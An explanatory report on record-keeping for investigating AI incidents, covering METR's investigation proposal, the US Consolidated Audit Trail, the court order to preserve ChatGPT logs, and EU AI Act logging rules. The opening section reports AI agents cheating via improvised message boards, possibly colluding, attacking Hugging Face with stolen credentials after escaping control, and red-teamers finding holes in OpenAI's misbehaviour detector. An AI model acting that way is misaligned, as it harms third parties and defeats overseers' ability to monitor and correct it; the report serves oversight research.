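On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the worst of them in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a report that May.

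The proposal divides an investigation into two parts. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. This part also covers whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, examining whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause.

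| Access in METR's proposal | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts with a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
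| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Retraining without selected parts of the data | None |

The searches of training data would probably add the most for the least effort. OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. If the searches showed that training had often rewarded agents that cheated with the help of such boards, that would be a strong lead on the cause, but proving it would still take the retraining experiments described earlier for chatbots.

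METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. The August report closely matches what METR suggests publishing first. A full investigation would need OpenAI to preserve the main model in working order, along with its training records. Encrypting the model keeps it out of circulation, and it can still be used for a later replay if OpenAI keeps the key.

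Blumenthal asked OpenAI to answer his questions by 24 September. Senator Josh Hawley, who plans a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI's role in the attack, sent 16 questions due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about the attack and similar incidents across the industry.

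OpenAI has also given METR and Redwood further access. In October METR reported that one employee from each organisation had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. This was longer than the six days in the summer, but the work tested whether OpenAI would notice another such incident and did not investigate what caused the July attack.

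## The central audit trail of American share trading

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades in American shares and share options. Regulators created it so that they could reconstruct fast, automated trading across many firms, and exchanges and stockbrokers must report to it every trading day. Algorithms place many of the orders it contains, but it isn't a machine-learning tool. It is relevant here as a working example of a shared store of records. OpenAI and Hugging Face had nothing like it in July, and each began with records the other couldn't see.

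### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. The fall temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

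Their staff published preliminary findings after twelve days. According to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010), they ran to 151 pages and drew on data about more than 19 billion traded shares and on each exchange's best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. The final report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Staff had also interviewed traders and firms, according to a statement by the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, in ThinkAdvisor (2010).

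The investigators concluded that one large sale had set off the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader decided to sell 75,000 e-mini contracts, which are futures on a share index, to protect an existing shareholding. The trader used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. If alarmed traders then doubled the volume, it would sell twice as fast.

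With a complete list of orders, an analyst could probably have worked out the 9 percent rule by comparing each minute's sales with the previous minute's volume, but the list would not have shown that the trader was hedging.

For decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper. In the late 1980s they replaced these with an electronic version, still known as the blue sheets. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the blue sheets cover completed trades but not orders that were changed or cancelled. Separate audit trails covered parts of the market. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error because they used different formats and sometimes shared no field that could be used to match their entries.

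The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, four months before the final report on the crash, so it was probably reacting more to the state of the records than to the report's findings. The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, so if the crash were repeated, it would hold only part of the evidence and would not include the sale of the 75,000 futures contracts.

### Twelve years from rule to full operation

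The SEC left the design to the exchanges and to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The commissioners approved the rule three to two, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). The SEC's official timeline, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, dates the adoption a week after that vote.

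| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | The SEC proposes the rule |
| 11 July 2012 | The commissioners vote to adopt it |
| 30 September 2014 | The exchanges and FINRA submit a plan |
| 15 November 2016 | The SEC approves the plan |
| April 2020 | The SEC lets brokers start reporting in five phases |
| 1 September 2021 | FINRA retires its older audit trail for shares |
| 15 July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA tell the SEC that the CAT is fully working |

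### One order's life

Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive or create an order, send it elsewhere, change it, cancel it or carry it out. When one firm passes an order to another, both report it. The CAT's operator, a subsidiary of FINRA, then links the reports into what the plan calls a daisy chain and gives every event in the chain the same order number.

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges. In this simplified version of the records, each firm gives the order its own number, and the sender and receiver record the same number for each transfer.

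| Time | Reported by | Event | Firm's number | Transfer number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives order for 1,000 shares | A17 | |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A | Sends it to Broker B | A17 | R5 |
| 10:00:00.005 | Broker B | Receives it from Broker A | B82 | R5 |
| 10:00:00.030 | Broker B | Sends 600 to Exchange X | B82 | R6 |
| 10:00:00.031 | Broker B | Sends 400 to Exchange Y | B82 | R7 |
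| 10:00:00.060 | Exchange X | Receives 600 | X301 | R6 |
| 10:00:00.061 | Exchange X | Trades 600 | X301 | |
| 10:00:00.062 | Exchange Y | Receives 400 | Y44 | R7 |
| 10:00:00.063 | Exchange Y | Trades 100 | Y44 | |
| 10:02:10.000 | Exchange Y | Cancels 300 at Broker B's request | Y44 | |

An investigator who starts from the trade on Exchange X can follow R6 back to Broker B and R5 back to Broker A, whose report leads to the customer. The blue sheets would show the 700 shares that traded but not the 300 that Broker B cancelled. Cancelled orders matter because some manipulators place orders they intend to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of demand. One cancellation doesn't prove this intent, but the same pattern repeated several hundred times in a week might.

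The timestamps show Broker B receiving the order 15 milliseconds before Broker A sent it because the firms' clocks differ. Under the clock rules in the SEC's latest proposal, summarised in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most clocks must stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, and those used only for manual orders within one second. Firms must check them before the market opens and again during the day. Two clocks within the 50-millisecond limit can still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is a long time for a trading algorithm. Here the shared number R5 shows which event came first, but nothing would show which of two unrelated orders that close together came first.

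If Broker B mistyped R5 as R50, Broker A's transfer would have no matching receipt, and the operator could ask the firms to correct it. The same gap would appear if Broker B reported nothing. The other firm's report can therefore reveal an event that a firm never logged, which a hash chain can't do. This works only for events that involve two firms, because if Broker A held the order without passing it on, nobody else would have a record of the delay.

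Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade and should hear about errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after the trade. Corrections are due on the third day, and the corrected, linked records by the sixth. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) notes that regulators can ask for interim links if they need them sooner. This schedule is too slow to help stop a crash, but it is much faster than the work of reconstructing trades in the summer of 2010.

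Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may query the store, and only for regulatory purposes. An investor suing a broker can't query it, so even with the CAT, someone in the Benavides family's position would have had to ask the other side for its records.

### Removing the names

The original plan was to store customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped the Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges and FINRA delete the older personal data.

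Regulators can still follow one person's trading across several brokers. Each broker turns the customer's social security number into a code and sends it to an isolated system, which turns that code into a customer number. An investigator who finds suspicious trading under a customer number has to ask a broker whose it is. The method is less reliable for foreigners, who may have given different identity documents to different brokers and so have several numbers.

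Removing names from the CAT reduced what a thief could steal from it, but moved some of the risk to the blue sheets, which regulators now use to get names. One commenter told the SEC that a single blue sheet response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of social security numbers in plain text. The trade records still in the CAT aren't entirely anonymous, because someone who already knew a few of a person's trades might be able to find the matching customer number and read the rest.

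The plan requires encryption, multi-factor login and logs of who has used the data. In its April 2026 review, the SEC also asked the public what would stop an official from using the CAT to target someone out of personal, competitive or political hostility. Encryption does little to prevent this, because the official would have a valid login.

### Ten times the expected data

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges and FINRA at first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. The plan allowed for about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. One reason volume is so high is that computers now update option prices constantly. The median number of option quotes per day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

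The estimate was roughly $3.80 per million records. The first 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume is about $1.60 per million events. If records and events are roughly comparable, each CAT entry cost less to handle than planned, and the overrun came from the number of entries.

Firms must all report the same events but can submit them in a range of formats, which the operator has to convert. SEC staff say the variety also makes the data harder to interpret. The agency has asked whether everyone should use one industry standard, a question that might have been cheaper to settle before reporting began.

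The exchanges and FINRA reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million by cutting functions and storage, but that is still 2.8 times the estimate. Katten reports that in September 2025 the SEC let the operator delete data after five years instead of six. In March 2026 the SEC shortened the period to three years, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). An investigator who uncovers a four-year-old fraud may now have to rely on whatever records the brokers have kept.

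Building the system cost more than $1 billion, according to Jones Day (2025). The law firm represented the trading company Citadel Securities in a lawsuit over the CAT's funding, so its client had an interest in a high cost figure.

### Who pays

The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT jointly and vote on how to run it. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. Brokers had an advisory committee but no vote.

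In 2023 the SEC approved a funding scheme that let the exchanges pass their whole share of the costs on to brokers. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the scheme as arbitrary. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) reports that the court objected to the exchanges shifting their costs while keeping control, and to the SEC's reliance on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the system intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025), and the exchanges and FINRA kept it running with reserve money.

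The SEC approved a temporary replacement funding model in March 2026. For each trade, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The exchanges may not pass their third directly on to their members through a new fee. The power to bill brokers expires on 31 March 2028. Citadel Securities and the association promptly sued again.

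In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same data to the SEC or its contractor. SIFMA, the main trade body for brokers, supported public funding, as did FINRA, Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. Accounting Today reported in August that a change was unlikely before late 2027.

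Investors would probably still pay for the CAT if it were publicly funded. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which will probably pass them on to brokers and their customers. The main change would be that the SEC, which uses the data, would have to justify the cost to Congress. Under the old arrangement, the exchanges controlled the budget and hoped brokers would pay it.

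### The case for and against one store

Supporters can point to a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of another party's large order), in which CNA reports that the SEC cited CAT data. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC there is "no realistic fallback". Even brokers who resented CAT's cost objected when the exchanges and FINRA suggested abolishing customer numbers, because regulators would have sent them more requests for data instead.

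One alleged fraud case shows that investigators use the CAT, but they might also have caught the trader with the blue sheets, though more slowly. Better evidence would be how long similar investigations took before and after the CAT, or how many cases regulators had to drop for lack of linked records. The brokers' objection is fairly persuasive because it went against their usual interest in a smaller system.

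Critics object to the scale of the surveillance and its legal basis. *Victory for liberty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. The American Securities Association has argued that collecting personal data without suspicion violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. NCLA (2025), a civil liberties group, says that Congress never authorised the database and that its fees amount to a tax nobody voted for. The SEC says that the law on securities exchanges gives it the authority. A separate lawsuit in Texas challenges that authority. In February 2026, the court extended an existing pause in that case until 15 July at the SEC's request.

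Removing names from the CAT somewhat weakened the constitutional complaint but not the argument about authority, which concerns who may order such a database, whatever it contains. Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, contributed, called for abolishing the CAT, but the SEC under Atkins has concluded that it needs the system.

### Borrowing from the CAT for AI records

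Share trading was unusually well suited to a central store of records. A few kinds of event describe almost everything that can happen to an order, and a purchase of 600 shares means the same thing at every broker. The reporting firms are all registered, and the SEC could compel them to report. The system still took twelve years after the rule was adopted to become fully operational.

AI has none of these advantages to the same degree. The lenders, hospitals and software companies that use AI answer to different regulators, often in different countries. An agent has no equivalent of a social security number on which to base a lasting identity, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials. Records of AI agents also consist largely of text, which is bulkier and often more private than a price and a quantity.

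The CAT records what someone ordered but not why. Patterns of orders are often enough for a regulator looking for manipulation to decide whom to question. A refused loan applicant, however, already knows the outcome, so she would learn nothing new from a central store of refusals that left out the inputs and cut-offs. A regulator could still use it to notice that one lender refuses far more people than the others.

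Reporting by both sides seems the most useful idea to borrow. If an agent's operator and the service the agent contacts both logged each request under a shared number, comparing the logs would reveal an omission by either, as it does when Broker B fails to report. But an agent that has escaped its operator's control would probably not attach the number, and its requests could be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary ones that also lack one.

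The older blue sheets may suit many AI cases better than the CAT. Firms keep their own records in a common format, without a central database, and have ten business days to answer a regulator's request. This would be enough for a complaint about one lender, provided the lender had kept the records and answered honestly. It works badly when nobody knows which firm to ask. For a week after the July attack, Hugging Face didn't know that the agents were OpenAI's, and a regulator who could only request records wouldn't have known to ask OpenAI.

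## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

A regulator can examine a firm's records only if the firm has kept them. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, including those users had asked it to delete, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI kept the conversations itself in separate tables, so the order did not create a shared schema or a shared store. The dispute was about how long one company must keep its own logs and who may read them.

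The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles for users. The logs matter mainly for the second claim.

### The order of 13 May

In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve its logs. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By 13 May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this voluntarily, and the publishers had given Wang figures suggesting a large volume of deletions. In her *Order* (2025), issued that day, she told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", whether at a user's request or because of a privacy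 law.

The publishers based their case on the fact that deleted conversations can't be recovered. If the logs turned out not to matter, OpenAI could delete them later, but if it deleted logs that did matter, they would be gone for good. OpenAI answered that the order would harm its users, who weren't parties to the case and had been promised deletion. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the judge the next day that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

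Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May rejected that request to reconsider. At a hearing later that month, she said the order to keep the logs was "not forever" and the data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

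That inference seems weak on its own, since people also delete chats about an illness or a job search. A search of the deleted conversations could test it. According to the publishers' later motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), the court ordered a search of this kind, but the result is blacked out in the public copy.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands*, it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with a zero-retention arrangement, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or responses.

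OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to hold the logs it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers named, most of them apparently news sites.

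### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI later handed over a different set of logs. They dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

OpenAI compresses older conversations for long-term storage, and only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of The New York Times. The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million.

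OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about whether the publishers should receive the whole sample. OpenAI offered to search it for the publishers' names and for runs of words that matched their articles, and to hand over what it found. It would describe the rest only through labels and other data that didn't reveal the text. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI argued that the others included intimate letters, questions about immigration status and people's finances. It also complained that the court had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure. In a letter to the judge, the publishers called the privacy objection a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

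Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026. Wang reasoned that conversations containing copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, while the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out the three privacy safeguards she relied on: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers' side could do with the material. Stein rejected OpenAI's comparison to a wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

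The argument about relevance is fairly strong. Measuring how rare copying is requires knowing how many conversations contain none, and the publishers couldn't have checked what a search run by OpenAI had missed. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, for example, contained less than a third of the relevant activity. The privacy reasoning is less convincing, because someone who chose to ask ChatGPT about a divorce in 2023 was hardly agreeing to share it with a newspaper's lawyers as well as OpenAI.

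### What the sample showed

OpenAI delivered the conversations on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the end of fact-finding. The publishers say this version still hid many of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

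In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI deleted over a million of the sampled conversations while the preservation order was in force and had to substitute others. A processing error led it to replace another 731,402. The publishers put the total at 10 percent of the sample, although their figures come to nearer 9. They also claim that OpenAI "took no steps" to comply with the order. Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with the agreement they signed in October 2025, which refers to separate tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. But those tables may not have protected the older conversations in the sample. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search.

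OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or one in about 830,000. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions.

The count also depends on what users had already deleted. Suppose deleted conversations made up a tenth of the total and contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest. The true rate would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the rate in the surviving conversations. Nobody has published evidence for such a difference, but a sample of the surviving conversations can't rule it out. On 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,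 US government included, against New York Times*).

### How long providers keep conversations

The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reports that OpenAI normally deletes data after 30 days. For ChatGPT, this applies to chats that the user has deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI keeps other chats in long-term storage. Other providers' retention periods vary with the product and the user's settings.

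| Service | Usual retention period |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, conversation left in the account | Until the user deletes it |
| ChatGPT, deleted or temporary conversation | About 30 days |
| OpenAI API | 30 days |
| Claude, commercial customers | 30 days; up to two years after a detected breach of the usage policies |
| Claude, personal accounts (terms announced in August 2025) | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise 30 days after deletion |
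| Google's Gemini app (2025 default) | 18 months |
| Zero-retention contract | None |

Providers change these terms often, so an investigator needs the ones in force on the day of the conversation.

Suppose a clinic runs a booking assistant on a provider's API with 30-day retention and keeps no log of its own. On 1 March 2027 the assistant wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, and on 31 March the provider deletes the exchange. On 15 April a hospital doctor works out why the patient fell ill, and the patient's lawyer writes to tell the provider to preserve its records. The provider can comply fully, but the exchange is already gone, though the same letter on 20 March would have saved it. A bill may show that the clinic used the service that day, and the patient may have a screenshot, but neither would contain the system prompt or any documents the software had added.

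With a zero-retention contract, even a letter on 2 March would have come too late. Such contracts protect patients from a leak at the provider, but they mean that only the clinic could have kept a record. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) describes organisations rushing to sign them after the preservation order. The order was meant to save evidence, but it may have led some companies to choose contracts that will leave less of it in future cases.

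### What survives each compromise

Storing only hashes takes up little space and reveals little. If the patient still has the conversation, its hash can confirm that the text is genuine, and an investigator can then use it in an account or a replay. If every copy is gone, the account can show only that some message passed at a certain time. Hashes of short entries are less private, because someone can hash every possible entry and look for a match. There are at most a billion nine-digit social security numbers, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes. Adding a long secret value to each entry before hashing prevents this, but someone has to keep the secret for later checks.

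Redaction preserves most of the account if the software removes the right words. It usually prevents an exact replay, because the model would receive different text. Replacing a patient's age with a blank could change the advice, and an investigator could no longer test whether the age had caused the original advice. A filter built to protect users can also remove what the case is about, as it did when it hid the publishers' own names. Keeping a sealed original would solve both problems, but it would also mean keeping the private text.

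Encryption lets a company postpone the choice. The company encrypts each conversation with a separate key and destroys the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable, including those on backup tapes. Until then, the full record survives and can be used for a replay or a causal test if someone has also kept the model. Afterwards, only the unencrypted fields remain readable, such as the time and the model version. OpenAI could have given the keys for chats that users had deleted to a court-appointed custodian, so that nobody at the company could read those chats while the judges decided. The court would still have had to decide whether the publishers' lawyers should read them.

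Another option is to keep full records longer only for uses where a mistake would do serious harm, such as loans or medical advice. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, requiring logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. All three levels of reconstruction remain possible for these uses if the model is still available, but no records of other uses remain after the ordinary period. Somebody also has to classify each use in advance, which is difficult because a system can go beyond its intended use, as happened with the clinic's assistant that was only supposed to book appointments.

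A secure room lets investigators read the full text without taking it away. It can support an account, a replay and a causal finding, but only if the room contains the model and enough computing power to run it. OpenAI set up such a room in San Francisco, where the publishers could inspect its training data on laptops it provided. The publishers said they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. Whatever the reason, the party under investigation shouldn't hold the only copy of the investigators' work. A neutral operator could run the room and make backups.

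The secure room might also have worked for the 20 million conversations. The publishers' experts could have searched all of them there and taken out only the counts and the matching passages. They would have known how many conversations contained no copying, and most of the private material would have stayed in the room.

### Why removing names isn't enough

OpenAI's software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers from the sample. The company told the court that this leaves in information that is private even if it doesn't identify anyone, such as details of a user's finances. Several such details combined can also identify a person.

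A few details can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a user mentions living in a town of 20,000 people, having a job that one adult in 500 has, and caring for a child with a condition that affects one family in 1,000. If these facts are independent, we would expect 20,000 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 other people in the town to match. A neighbour would know who the user was. Long conversations contain many more such details, and no list of forbidden words covers them all.

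Search logs can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches about her town and people who shared her surname.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary on the order, goes too far in calling the protection offered by de-identification and the protective order "nonsense". Removing names makes casual recognition harder, and the protective order restricts what a lawyer who recognises someone may do with the information. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but some risk remains as long as the text exists, so a court should also ask how many people will read it and for how long.

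### What EU law requires of evidence logs

The GDPR treats a conversation as personal data if someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. It usually still applies after names are replaced with codes, at least for the company that can reverse the codes. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A recipient of full chat transcripts would often struggle to show that it had no such way.

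Anyone who keeps such logs as evidence needs a legal ground. A legal obligation is a valid ground only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American court order isn't enough by itself. The company may instead rely on its legitimate interest in bringing or defending a claim, unless the users' interests outweigh it. It must tell people why it holds their data, keep only what is necessary for that purpose, secure it, and delete it when it is no longer needed. Health information and other sensitive data have extra protection, with an exception for data necessary for a legal claim.

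The right to have data erased has a similar exception, so a user can't destroy evidence in a dispute by asking for deletion. The exception covers only data needed for the legal claim. Sending the logs to a court outside Europe needs a separate justification, because the GDPR doesn't treat a foreign judgment as sufficient.

A company that receives a complaint should identify the relevant conversations, record why it is keeping them, restrict who can open them, and set a date to review the decision. These steps would have been easy for the clinic's one patient, but it would be much harder to justify keeping every European user's deleted chats because a few might contain a newspaper article.

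## The EU logging rule, its draft standards and the American audit laws

The GDPR limits how long companies may keep personal records, while the EU's AI Act requires the providers of some AI systems to create records. The Act's logging rule covers systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people for credit, sort job applicants or assess who is entitled to welfare. Each provider builds its own logging and no regulator collects the logs, so the Act creates neither shared code nor a shared store of records. Whether it leads to a shared schema depends largely on two technical standards, which were still drafts in late 2026.

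### What the logs must make possible

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance check and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

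*Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, points out that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. Providers have to work that out from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment. Article 12 doesn't mention scores, cut-offs or human overrides.

All three purposes concern how the system behaves. A log kept for them may also explain why a particular person was refused, but the article doesn't require it to.

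Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a police watchlist. These logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose a camera compares 50,000 faces with a watchlist and reports 20 matches, five of them wrong. An auditor could use the log to find the five errors, but not to count the wanted people the system missed, because the EU rule doesn't require keeping faces that didn't match. That omission is defensible, since keeping the other 49,980 faces would be a serious intrusion on privacy. It is harder to justify leaving out the model version and the similarity threshold for a match, which an auditor would need to replay the comparisons.

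### Who keeps the logs and who may see them

Providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so if a lender uses a supplier's scoring model, whichever company doesn't host the model may have no logs to keep.

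The appliedAI Institute advises companies to keep logs for the longer period if another law also applies. But Article 19 sets the period at six months unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, so another law could apparently shorten it too.

Banks and other financial institutions that are providers must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, according to the Future of Life Institute text. This may mean a longer retention period, but not necessarily for people who were refused a loan, since a rule that ties retention to the life of a loan would not cover them.

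The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for keeping logs is six months. An investigator in the third year could therefore read how the developer designed the model but might find no record of the decision in dispute. The Finnish ombudsman's inquiry took more than a year, over twice the minimum for logs.

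Several bodies can ask for information, with different powers.

| Who asks | What they can get | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority (for a bank, normally its financial supervisor) | Logs, documentation and training data; source code only if other checks are not enough | Mainly the provider |
| Body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality ombudsman | Information and documents it needs for its work, in machine-readable form | The market surveillance authority, which asks the provider or deployer if necessary |
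| The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The powers of a market surveillance authority, plus orders to give access, explain a system or retain data | Mainly companies that built both a general-purpose model and the system based on it |
| The person affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer |

The second and third rows reflect amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An equality ombudsman now has to go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. Because logs may be gone after six months, this extra step could leave the ombudsman without the evidence.

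The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy and seal records, appoint outside auditors, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. It can also order a company to keep data, which addresses the problem in the ChatGPT case without a lawsuit. But it has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and a company could lawfully delete the logs long before then unless the AI Office has ordered it to keep them.

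These provisions give an applicant no right to the logs. Her right to an explanation is broader than the GDPR's in one respect. It doesn't require a fully automated decision, so it would cover a refusal in which an underwriter relied on a score.

### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category could cover a credit model that scores men lower than women.

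| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

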